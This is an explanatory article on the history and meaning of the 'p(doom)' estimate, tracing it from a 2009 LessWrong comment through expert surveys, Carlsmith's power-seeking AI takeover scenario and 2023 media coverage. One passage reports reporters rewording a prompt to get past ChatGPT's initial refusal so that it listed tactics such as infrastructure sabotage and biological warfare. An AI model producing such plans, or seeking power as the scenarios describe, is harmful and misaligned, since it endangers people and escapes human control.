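# How the p(doom) question spread from rationalist forums to the media

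## What is p(doom) and what does a number for it mean?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. What counts as "doom" varies with the speaker. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People who discuss the risks of AI ask one another for the figure and say things like "my p(doom) is 10%".

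The AI safety education site AISafety.info explains in *What is "p(doom)"?* that the term refers to the chance that a catastrophe happens, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. The term does not imply an inescapable fate, although the word "doom" suggests one in ordinary English. A person with a p(doom) of 30% may well believe that the figure would fall if governments or companies behaved differently.

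The term p(doom) is part of the vocabulary of two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. The rationalist community formed around a group of blogs, above all LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky created in 2009. Rationalists value explicit probabilities and the study of bias. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and they have their own site, the Effective Altruism Forum. Technical writing on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, appears on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. Offline, rationalists are most active in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them share houses and where Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute does its research. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading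 AI companies, are also based there.

### Probability as degree of belief

Many people first learn about probability as a frequency. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing a hundred balls and counting. The blogger Scott Alexander uses this urn in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* to explain the objection that numbers like p(doom) can't be checked this way because the future happens only once. He then argues against that objection. Past cases also help little, because humanity has never gone extinct and the historical frequency is therefore zero. One can include extinctions of other species or events that killed large numbers of people, but AISafety.info advises treating the resulting rates with caution.

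A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how confident a person is that something will happen. The idea goes back to at least 1847, when the mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote that by degree of probability we mean, or ought to mean, degree of belief (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*).

Philosophers have long used bets to measure confidence. For the statistician Bruno de Finetti, your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who gives an event 20% thinks 20 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. Bookmakers would write this as odds of 4 to 1 against, since 80% divided by 20% is 4. AISafety.info offers, as the nearest everyday parallel to a p(doom), the confidence a sports fan can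 have about the result of a match between two teams that have never played each other.

The betting analysis also gives a reason why a person's numbers should be consistent. Suppose someone gives 10% to AI causing human extinction and 10% to AI causing a permanent catastrophe that leaves survivors, but only 15% to either happening. A bettor sells him a £1 ticket on each outcome for 10 pence apiece, and buys from him, for 15 pence, a £1 ticket that pays out on either. The bettor keeps 5 pence whatever happens, because the payouts cancel if one of the outcomes occurs and no ticket pays out if neither does. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and a person whose numbers obey the rules of probability is safe from it.

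Nobody would be left to collect on that extinction ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar bet, by a man who stood to win a million pounds if the world ended during the solar eclipse of August 1999. Because a prize may lose its value when the event occurs, some philosophers identify a person's degree of belief with the odds they regard as fair to both sides, whether or not they would place the bet. A person with vague opinions might still find a range of prices acceptable rather than a single price, and someone who answers the p(doom) question with "between 10% and 30%" may be describing that state of mind.

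Obeying the rules of probability is a weak test, since a person at 1% and a person at 99% can both pass it. Calibration is a harder test that forecasters use. If a person is well calibrated, about 20% of the things they call 20% likely happen. Alexander cites studies in which people who often use probabilities are well calibrated, and he points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record in contests and prediction markets. This is good evidence that percentages for unrepeatable events can carry information. It applies only partly to p(doom), because forecasters build a record by answering many questions that get resolved, such as whether Congress will impeach a president. There is no such series of questions for existential catastrophe, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI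 more lightly than probabilities about impeachment, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to state a lightly held opinion.

A percentage also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. In Alexander's example, the chance of heads is 50% for a coin you know is fair, and also 50% for a coin you suspect is biased without knowing in which direction. Similarly, a researcher who has thought about AI for a decade and a stranger who heard of it a minute ago can both say 20%. People's numbers may also drift from day to day with whatever they happen to be thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new.

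### Why these communities use numbers

The usual argument for stating beliefs as percentages is that words are vague. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a story popular with forecasters from a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. An adviser wrote that the plan for the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, had a "fair chance". He later said that he had meant a 25% chance of success, but President Kennedy read the phrase as more encouraging. The same thing can happen with AI. Two people who say "I'm optimistic" may sound as if they agree, even if one puts the risk below 1% and the other puts it below 20%.

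Alexander imagines a space expert who calls it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and then needs a stronger phrase for reaching the Andromeda galaxy. Each further distinction needs another phrase, and listeners have to guess what probability each phrase stands for. Whole percentages give the expert about a hundred levels, and everyone already knows their order.

Effective altruists have a further reason, which concerns decisions more than conversation. Somebody choosing between a career in AI safety and one in global health already relies on a rough sense of how likely an AI catastrophe is. A commenter on *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* argues that making these probabilities explicit should improve people's reasoning, since they will act on such hunches anyway. The commenter concedes that the resulting numbers may contradict one another, but suspects that the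 unstated beliefs would have been just as inconsistent.

Outsiders often find it strange to state a belief as a numerical probability. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* describes a typical conversation in which Alice calls something 20% likely and Bob replies that she just made the number up. In a sense Bob is right, because Alice didn't measure anything. But if she had said "unlikely", she would have been relying on the same judgement and telling him less about it.

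All of this assumes that speaker and listener mean the same event by "doom". They often do not, which is one reason some people in these circles object to the term "p(doom)".

### Which outcomes, by when, and on what condition

The broadest disagreement is over what counts as doom. Some people mean that every human dies. Others follow the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People could survive such a catastrophe and even live comfortably afterward. *Quick polls on AGI doom* reports that many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would consider an AI takeover an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly, because humanity's prospects would have shrunk permanently. A commenter on *Taboo p(doom)* notes that two people may give the same number while one pictures machines stripping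 human bodies for their atoms and the other pictures a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. These outcomes might require quite different preventive measures.

Speakers also differ on which causes of doom they count. Some include only AI systems that pursue aims of their own, while others add catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Isaac King writes in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that many people also apply the term to dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war and climate change.

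An invented dialogue in the comments on King's post shows how badly people can misread each other's numbers. Alice says 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob thinks she means extinction and answers 5%. He considers a loss of control 95% likely but is willing to accept it in order to build AI. They appear to be 85 points apart on the risk, but they differ by only five points on the event Alice had in mind. Their real disagreement, about whether losing control is tolerable, never comes up.

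The bare question also has no deadline. King lists "AI kills us within 5–10 years" and "AI kills us within 80–200 years" among its possible meanings, and says the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means any point in the indefinite future. If a person's beliefs are consistent, their number for a longer period must be at least as high as for a shorter one, since every catastrophe before 2040 is also a catastrophe before 2100. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who doubt that current AI methods will lead to human-level AI but expect such AI to be hard to align once someone builds it. They may give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030.

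Then there is the question of what the speaker takes for granted. Many answers are conditional estimates, probabilities that assume something else happens first. The usual condition is the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Quick polls on AGI doom* defines P(doom) in just this way, as the probability of doom given AGI. Others assume superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and others assume nothing and include the chance that AGI never arrives. In symbols, P(catastrophe | AGI) is the probability of catastrophe given AGI, with the vertical bar read as "given". If one ignores catastrophes that AI might cause without AGI, the two kinds of estimate stand in a simple relation:

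P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI)

An estimate can also rest on unstated assumptions about human behaviour. One person may estimate the risk if nobody makes a special effort at safety, while another may account for the precautions people are likely to take.

A forecaster can close most of these gaps in a few words. Alexander, for example, gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. This estimate specifies an outcome and a date, and it is not conditional on AGI arriving first.

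### A worked example

Dana and her numbers are invented. She thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds AGI this century. If that happens, she puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the century at 25%. Half of that risk is extinction, and the other half is a permanent catastrophe with survivors. She expects a fifth of the extinction risk to fall in the next ten years. She ignores the possibility that AI short of AGI causes a catastrophe.

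Someone now asks for her p(doom). Her reply depends on what she takes the asker to mean.

| What the asker means | Calculation | Dana's answer | As odds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe this century, if someone builds AGI | given directly | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| Existential catastrophe this century | 80% × 25% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Human extinction this century | 20% × 1/2 | 10% | 9 to 1 |
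| Human extinction in the next ten years | 10% × 1/5 | 2% | 49 to 1 |

Dana's largest answer is more than twelve times her smallest, though she has not changed her mind about anything. The wording has not swayed her either, although experiments suggest that it can sway real people. Someone who heard her say 25% on Monday and 2% on Tuesday might wrongly conclude that she had received very good news in between.

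Two people can also give the same number while holding different beliefs, which is harder to notice. Suppose a second invented person, Emil, gives AGI only a 25% chance this century but considers catastrophe 80% likely if it comes. His probability of catastrophe this century is 25% × 80%, or 20%, the same as Dana's, yet they disagree about nearly everything that produced the figure. King says people may be divided on questions such as whether large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are capable of AGI at all, and whether superintelligence will be hard to align. Emil could be more sceptical than Dana on the first question and more pessimistic on the second.

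Dana and Emil both say 20% now, but they would disagree sharply if they learned that someone had built AGI and learned nothing else. Under the standard rule for learning from evidence, a person who becomes certain of a fact should adopt the probability they previously held conditional on that fact. Dana would therefore move to 25% and Emil to 80%.

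## Where did the expression come from?

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted on LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler thought people were overestimating the probability of doom, and he used the expression while asking why. By "doom" he meant the end of the world from any cause, not AI in particular.

### Tim Tyler's comments

Tyler was replying to "This Failing Earth", Yudkowsky's gloomy post about the state of human civilisation. Tyler called it "a bit of a down post" and said humanity's position looked "pretty sweet" to him. The environment seemed to him more benign than one should expect from the mere fact that intelligent beings had evolved in it. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that if a technological path leads from prehistory to space colonisation, it is no miracle that intelligent creatures find it. Tyler admitted that he had no hard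 scientific case and was only giving his impression.

He then tried to explain why so many other people were gloomier. Those who warned of great risks, he noticed, were often the same people who had plans to save the world. He guessed that the wish to play the hero came first and the prophecy followed from it. He also called the end of the world probably the most repeated incorrect prediction of all time. His example was the Doomsday Clock, with which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. Tyler complained that it had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over 50 years, and wondered whether this had something to do with marketing the Bulletin. (The clock had actually moved a good deal, and in 1991 it stood at seventeen minutes to midnight.)

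Someone objected that the world's survival so far is not evidence, and that there are now plausible ways for it to end that did not exist before. Tyler replied that he had meant the length of time the world had lasted, which he did consider evidence. He wrote that he had been wondering why p(doom) had apparently been "so consistently overestimated", and suggested that the reason might be attention-seeking. People paid attention when the astronomer Martin Rees gave a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*, and Tyler thought that politicians such as Al Gore had also learned that "doom sells".

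The objection about survival rests on a selection effect. Nobody can look back on a history in which everyone died, so every observer sees an unbroken record of survival, however large the danger was. Tyler's answer still has some force. If civilisations ran a 50% risk of extinction every century, only about one in a million would last twenty centuries, so a long record is much less surprising if the risk was low. Philosophers who study such effects disagree about how strong this reasoning is. It also doesn't answer the second objection, because a thousand years without nuclear weapons is little evidence about the danger from them.

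Tyler also could not have known that Rees's figure was too high. Rees published it in 2003 as an estimate for the whole 21st century, and Tyler wrote only eight years into it. Even if civilisation reaches 2100, that will not refute a 50% forecast of its collapse, because the forecast also gives a 50% chance of no collapse.

In another LessWrong argument, a commenter disputed Tyler's view that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used doom to raise money. The commenter replied that doom was a bad message for raising money. A charity for earthworms would probably raise more, the commenter said, a quick and painless death in 50 years frightens hardly anyone, and outsiders mocked the whole idea as the "rapture of the nerds". This fairly described the subject's standing at the time, but the claim that "Doom sells" was more plausible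 by 2023, when a p(doom) could make a headline.

### Did later users take the term from Tyler?

In January 2025, Tyler claimed on the talk page of Wikipedia's p(doom) article that he had coined the term. Writing in the *New York Times*, the journalist Kevin Roose had already traced it to 2009. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article in the French-language Canadian newspaper *L'Express*, repeats Roose's finding that a Boston programmer seems to have used the term first, and adds that Yudkowsky later popularised it. Because the article relies on Roose, it is not independent support. The best evidence is the comment itself, which is still on LessWrong.

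The rival account is that AI researchers coined the term as an inside joke. In a July 2023 headline, ABC News in Australia called it a "dark in-joke". As late as August 2025, the Wikipedia article *P(doom)* described the term as "originating as an inside joke among AI researchers", without giving an example or a date. By March 2026, the article said instead that the term began as shorthand in the rationalist community and among AI researchers. Wikipedia's editors have since added that Tyler "presumably" used it first, citing his comment and Roose's article, both of which had been public for years.

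The two accounts are compatible. Tyler's comment shows that the expression existed in writing by May 2009, and the joke account describes how a group of people used it later. It would be hard to argue that the joke came first without an earlier example.

Later users did not necessarily take the term from Tyler. LessWrong's readers routinely wrote probabilities in the form P(A), so anyone who wanted a short name for the probability of doom could have arrived at "p(doom)" independently. Tyler did not explain the expression, presumably because he expected readers to understand it at sight, and an expression that clear is easy to reinvent. Showing that the term came from his comment would require a later writer who credited him or a series of uses leading back to it, and Wikipedia and L'Express provide neither.

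The community was also unlikely to copy Tyler, who persistently criticised its views on AI. One user wrote that it was hard to tell whether he realised that people would misinterpret him. The phrase could still have spread from him, but if it did, it lost his meaning, because most people who now state a p(doom) are talking about AI and many of them are trying to warn others.

### Alexander Kruel's interviews

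The practice of asking many people for the same number has a clearer history. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing scientists to ask their views on the risks of AI. On LessWrong, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* dates the interviews from 2011 to 2013. *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by the research project AI Impacts, counts 37 interviewees but gives 2012 as the probable end date.

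Kruel's standard email, which LessWrong's *interview series on risks from ai* reproduces, addressed each recipient as "a noted expert". He explained that he was not a journalist, had no academic post and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog, and he listed the people he had already interviewed. His aim was to find out how academics perceived the risks, and he did not claim to be measuring the risks themselves. Respondents included the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier.

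Shane Legg answered in May 2011. Kruel introduced him as a researcher who worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. He did not mention DeepMind, the AI company Legg had helped to found, although, as NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* notes, it was already a year old. The question about risk came in words and again in symbols:

P(negative consequences | badly done AI) = ?

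P(extremely negative consequences | badly done AI) = ?

Kruel defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering. Legg replied that much depended on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. A list of p(doom)s later dated this answer to 2025.

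Legg considered prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently. Though uncertain about extinction, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, but said he knew little about pathogens. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. He told Kruel that awareness of the risk was too low, but he feared that once the mainstream began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

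In 2011, readers of the interview were already disagreeing about both the outcome and the word for it. One disagreed with him about extinction, arguing that intelligent machines would want to know about history and so would probably keep some humans, or at least enough information to recreate them. Another pointed out that most people who hear "extinction" imagine everyone dying, and would not guess that the commenter had stored information in mind. The first commenter then insisted that he expected living humans to survive too.

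Most of Kruel's interviewees were far less worried than Legg. In what AI Impacts calls an arbitrary selection of their answers, Brandon Rohrer's estimate was below 1%, Tim Finin's was 0.1% and Peter Gacs's was near 1%. Paul Cohen said "near zero", and Pat Hayes said "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." AI Impacts concludes that most respondents seemed to find extinction from human-level AI implausible. The twenty who gave full sets of dates still generally expected such AI within decades, with median answers of a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070.

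Some respondents declined to give a probability of extinction. Pei Wang thought it made little sense to speak of probability here, except in a non-mathematical sense. J. Storrs Hall called extinction unlikely but not inconceivable, and imagined it happening if one military built AI into a doomsday device and another called its bluff. Michael Dyer put the chance that humans would lose their dominance at 100%, and said that whether they then went extinct would depend on whether their "robot masters" kept some of them around. Dyer was among the most pessimistic people Kruel reached, but a list of extinction probabilities would not capture his answer.

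The condition in the question also gave trouble. One interviewee complained that the phrase "badly done AI" pushed the probability around, since an AI that caused no harm could hardly have been done badly enough to count. He nevertheless broke one scenario into steps and multiplied some very rough numbers:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.000045

That is about one chance in 22,000. He warned that the scenario was fairly narrow, so the total probability of extinction from AI might be higher.

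Kruel revised the question as the series went on. He first defined "badly done" as AI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". In the latest version on LessWrong, he dropped "badly done" and asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction within 100 years if someone creates an AI of that kind.

Kruel's wording was clumsy, but it specified an outcome, a deadline and a condition, and the p(doom) question leaves out all three. The new condition was much broader than "badly done" sounded. Nobody knew how to prove that a general AI was safe, so almost any self-modifying AI that people might build would meet the condition.

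One LessWrong user feared that Kruel would put researchers off the subject by sending them a "wacky letter" about absurd-sounding claims without the arguments that connected them. The complaint had some basis. Besides asking about extinction, Kruel asked how likely an AI was to improve itself from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years. A professor who had never met the arguments for this might well dismiss the whole set of questions. For a time, the description of the series on LessWrong called it "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Another user found some of the questions cringe-inducing but was glad that Kruel had asked them.

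Outside LessWrong, the interviews could serve as reassurance. *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the Icelandic AI institute IIIM, said the answers of Kristinn Thorisson and John Laird had helped dispel concerns and misconceptions about AI.

Yudkowsky was already tying his institute's work to the number. In an argument with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan at about this time, he put the odds of "badly done AI" wiping out humanity at "easily larger than 10%". He said that if somebody could make a qualitative argument that the chance was below 1%, his institute would drop AI until it had dealt with more realistic dangers. Many of Kruel's professors gave answers near or below 1%, but these were short replies to a stranger's email rather than the kind of argument Yudkowsky had asked for.

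### The estimates of 2021 and 2022

Kruel had mostly questioned people who did not work on AI risk, but in 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people who did. He sent two questions to 117 of them, at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind as well as his own, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were about 20% and 30%.

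Bensinger's questions mentioned neither p(doom) nor extinction. They covered any drastic loss of future value from the stated cause, including one that everyone survives. The difference between his medians and the near-zero answers of 2011 is therefore weak evidence that experts had changed their minds. Bensinger asked about a broader outcome, and he surveyed people who had chosen to work on the problem, many presumably because they thought the risk was high. The 73 who did not reply might also have answered differently.

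In the same year, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Like Kruel's interviewee, he divided a scenario into steps and multiplied their probabilities, estimating each one on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened. The scenario involves highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation well enough to seek power over people.

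| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
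| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called the outcome an "existential catastrophe" and gave it a date, so readers could tell what the figure referred to and where they disagreed with him.

A weakness of the method is that small changes to the steps compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and leaving the last alone raises the product from about 5% to 12%. A person could easily shift by ten points on any of these questions without noticing. The chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, a problem Kruel's interviewee had raised about his own calculation. Carlsmith's result was more than a thousand times as large as the interviewee's, although the two men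 were not estimating quite the same thing.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essays were much more pessimistic. On April Fools' Day he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with more dignity. The date left some readers unsure how serious he was. He proposed to measure dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, whereas p(doom) is the probability of catastrophe. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 67% (from even odds to 2 to 1).

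This scale gives people a reason to keep working when success looks very unlikely, because doubling a tiny chance counts as much as doubling even odds. Yudkowsky joked about a project that doubles the chance of survival from 0% to 0%. He did not give an exact figure, but readers could easily infer that his probability of doom was close to 100%.

In June he followed it with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave many reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. To show how low his standards had become, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out a critical task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The 50% was a limit on the risk he would accept, not his forecast.

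Both essays made people ask how far they should trust Yudkowsky's judgement. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post written mostly after the April essay, begins by observing that people forming a view of AI risk tend to defer to those they respect. The post calls this reasonable, especially for newcomers who have not had time to study the arguments. But deference means that people's numbers are not independent. If ten people say 80% because they trust Yudkowsky, a listener learns much less than if each had reached 80% separately.

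Holden Karnofsky, co-head of Open Philanthropy, took a position between Carlsmith and Yudkowsky in August 2022. He imagined that somebody would develop transformative AI very soon, in a world much like the present one, and asked whether civilisation would survive. He called even this easier version of the question "far from easy". His main point was that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The 10–90% range began as a criticism of overconfidence, not as an estimate. Like Legg eleven years earlier, he gave two widely separated figures to show how little anyone knew. His range referred to the odds of "AI takeover" once transformative AI had arrived, and he did not call it p(doom).

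In September the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved its main probability estimates about AI far enough up or down. Its staff put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. Such estimates had seldom been used to decide how to spend money, but staff said that a large change in theirs would change the fund's grants.

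The fund labelled its estimate "P(misalignment x-risk|AGI)", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. In conversation, p(doom) often meant much the same thing, but the fund's label included the cause and the condition, and was too long to say comfortably. FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the contest's deadline, and the fund's staff resigned.

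## How did the question reach podcasts and the press in 2023?

People outside the rationalist community began to hear predictions of AI doom on podcasts in early 2023. Journalists began using the term "p(doom)" some months later. An Australian broadcaster explained it in July, and the *New York Times* followed in December.

The audience for such predictions had grown quickly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million monthly users, according to Mannie (2023) of Canada's Global News. She added that a year earlier, most people had never heard of a large language model. An interviewer in 2023 could expect listeners to know what a chatbot was, but not what alignment meant or why anyone would estimate the probability that the world would end.

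### The podcasts

On 20 February 2023, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, in an episode titled "We're All Gonna Die". He had set out the same view in his 2022 essays for LessWrong's readers, who had been arguing about the subject for years. The podcast took it to a new audience, most of whom had presumably tuned in to hear about cryptocurrency.

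OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* magazine he wrote, without giving a percentage, that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth.

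Lex Fridman released a long interview with Yudkowsky on 30 March, the day after the essay came out. Fridman began by asking what Yudkowsky thought of GPT-4. Towards the end he asked for advice for young people, and Yudkowsky told them not to expect a long life. A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a four-hour conversation in which he pressed Yudkowsky on his reasons.

Fridman called his episode "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization", and Patel's title began "Why AI Will Kill Us". Like the Bankless hosts, they wanted to reach people who had never visited LessWrong, and they advertised the danger in ordinary English. A listener could learn what Yudkowsky believed without encountering the term p(doom). A percentage would not have added much, since his claim that everybody is going to die already implied a high one.

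A number is more useful when the guest is worried but unsure. Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, went on Bankless in late April. He thought AI might well take over but was much less certain of it than Yudkowsky. He gave percentages, and newspapers soon put one of them in a headline. Both men were worried about AI, so listeners to both episodes needed the figures, or something like them, to see how far apart the two were.

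Patel interviewed Christiano in October and asked when AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would capture the whole energy output of a star. Christiano gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The milestone is a demanding test of ability, though it sounds fanciful, and both men knew which event and dates the estimates referred to. A podcast that runs for hours can also make up for the vagueness of the bare p(doom) question, because it has much more room than a newspaper article for the host to ask what the guest means and for the guest to object to the question.

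### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

At the beginning of May, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Fortune (2026) describes him as having left specifically so that he could speak freely about the risk, while Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that he also cited his age. The warning now came from someone who had helped to invent the technology and had just given up a job at one of the companies developing it, whereas Yudkowsky had taught himself the subject and worked at an institute he had founded.

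On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The technology site Slashdot ran a headline saying that industry leaders had warned of a "risk of extinction", and one reader there wondered whether people were still alive only because the machines could not yet look after themselves.

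The statement contains no probability, which probably made it easier to sign, since people who put the risk at 2% or at 90% can both want governments to take it seriously. The March letter didn't require signatories to state a figure either, and it grew from about a thousand signatures to some 33,000 by July. But readers who learned that the heads of the leading AI companies were worried about extinction would naturally want to know how likely they thought it was. Reporters could find out by asking the signatories one at a time, and people in the field already had a short way of putting the question.

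### ABC News, July 2023

ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) seems to have been the first news report about the expression "p(doom)". The Australian broadcaster published it in mid-July with its investigative programme *Background Briefing*. ABC reported that AI experts had lately been asking each other, "What's your p(doom)?", and added that the in-joke might also be one of the most important questions facing humanity.

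ABC assumed that its readers had never seen the term and explained each part. "Doom", it wrote, was subjective but generally meant a sophisticated, hostile AI acting beyond human control. A person's p(doom) was therefore their best guess, as a percentage, at the chance that AI would turn on humanity, "either of its own volition, or because it's deployed against us". The last few words widen the definition of doom, because an AI that people deploy against other people could still be under human control.

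*Background Briefing* then obtained a number from Bengio, who gave about 20%. In the words ABC printed he did not use the expression himself. He spoke of the probability that "it turns out catastrophic", and ABC supplied the label. The difference is small but it recurs throughout the coverage of 2023. When an article reports that someone "shared his p(doom)", the person may have answered a differently worded question. (The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, prints the same quotation from Bengio. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* offers it to readers as one of a set of expert comments, some of which give a p(doom).)

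ABC also reported that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a 50% chance that the world would enter what she calls the "obsolescence regime" by 2038. In that regime, chief executives need AI advisers to run their companies and generals need them to win wars. She thought such a world would be dangerous if its AI systems turned out to be deceptive. But the world could reach that point without a catastrophe following. A reader skimming the article for probabilities could easily have mistaken her 50% for a chance of catastrophe two and a half times as high as Bengio's.

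The article presented sceptics' views fairly but gave no p(doom) figures from them. It described LeCun as the third "godfather of AI" and quoted his remark that the idea of AI wiping out humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, explained that machines do not want anything and that a chatbot will wait for ever for the next letter. The only p(doom) in the article came from Bengio, who was trying to slow AI down. ABC did not claim to be taking a survey. But people who think a question is silly are less likely to answer it with a percentage, so figures gathered from the press will tend to leave them out.

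The rest of the presentation was theatrical. The article used pictures of stage magicians to illustrate an AI that conceals how it gets its results. The reporters also asked ChatGPT to play an AI that wanted to dominate humanity and to describe its tactics. It refused at first, but after they changed the prompt slightly, it listed tactics including infrastructure sabotage and biological warfare. ABC had a clone of the reporter's voice read out the answer. Because the reporters had asked for such a plan, the answer is weak evidence that AI will turn on anyone, but it does make an abstract probability easier to picture.

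### The spread on social media

The term's rise on social media is harder to date than its arrival in the press. ABC wrote only that experts had been asking the question "lately". Valuetainment, an American media company, later wrote that p(doom) had gained popularity during the AI boom of 2023. Neither cited a social media post. Their accounts are consistent with a rise between the release of GPT-4 in March and ABC's report in July, or with a slower one that began with Yudkowsky's essays the year before.

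By the end of 2023, some people online were tracking how estimates of p(doom) changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, used the term in the table of contents of *AI #45* without defining it. He noted that as many estimates had gone up during the year as had gone down, and asked why. Given the year's alarming headlines, one might have expected nearly all of them to rise. Some people may have been reassured because governments and companies had begun to discuss the danger, or because the new chatbots seemed easier to steer than they had feared.

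### Kevin Roose and the December articles

The expression reached the American press after a crisis at OpenAI. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back within days. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, was interim chief executive for about 72 hours in between. He had said that his p(doom) could be as high as 50%. Valuetainment reports that he quickly played down his concerns because staff feared that a "doomer" would hold the company back.

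Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, published "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric" on 6 December, the same day a closed US Senate forum discussed doomsday risks from AI. He called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic" that was sweeping Silicon Valley. The estimates he gathered included one of about 15% from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. Khan was a lawyer and regulator, so the question had by then spread well beyond people who build AI or study its risks.

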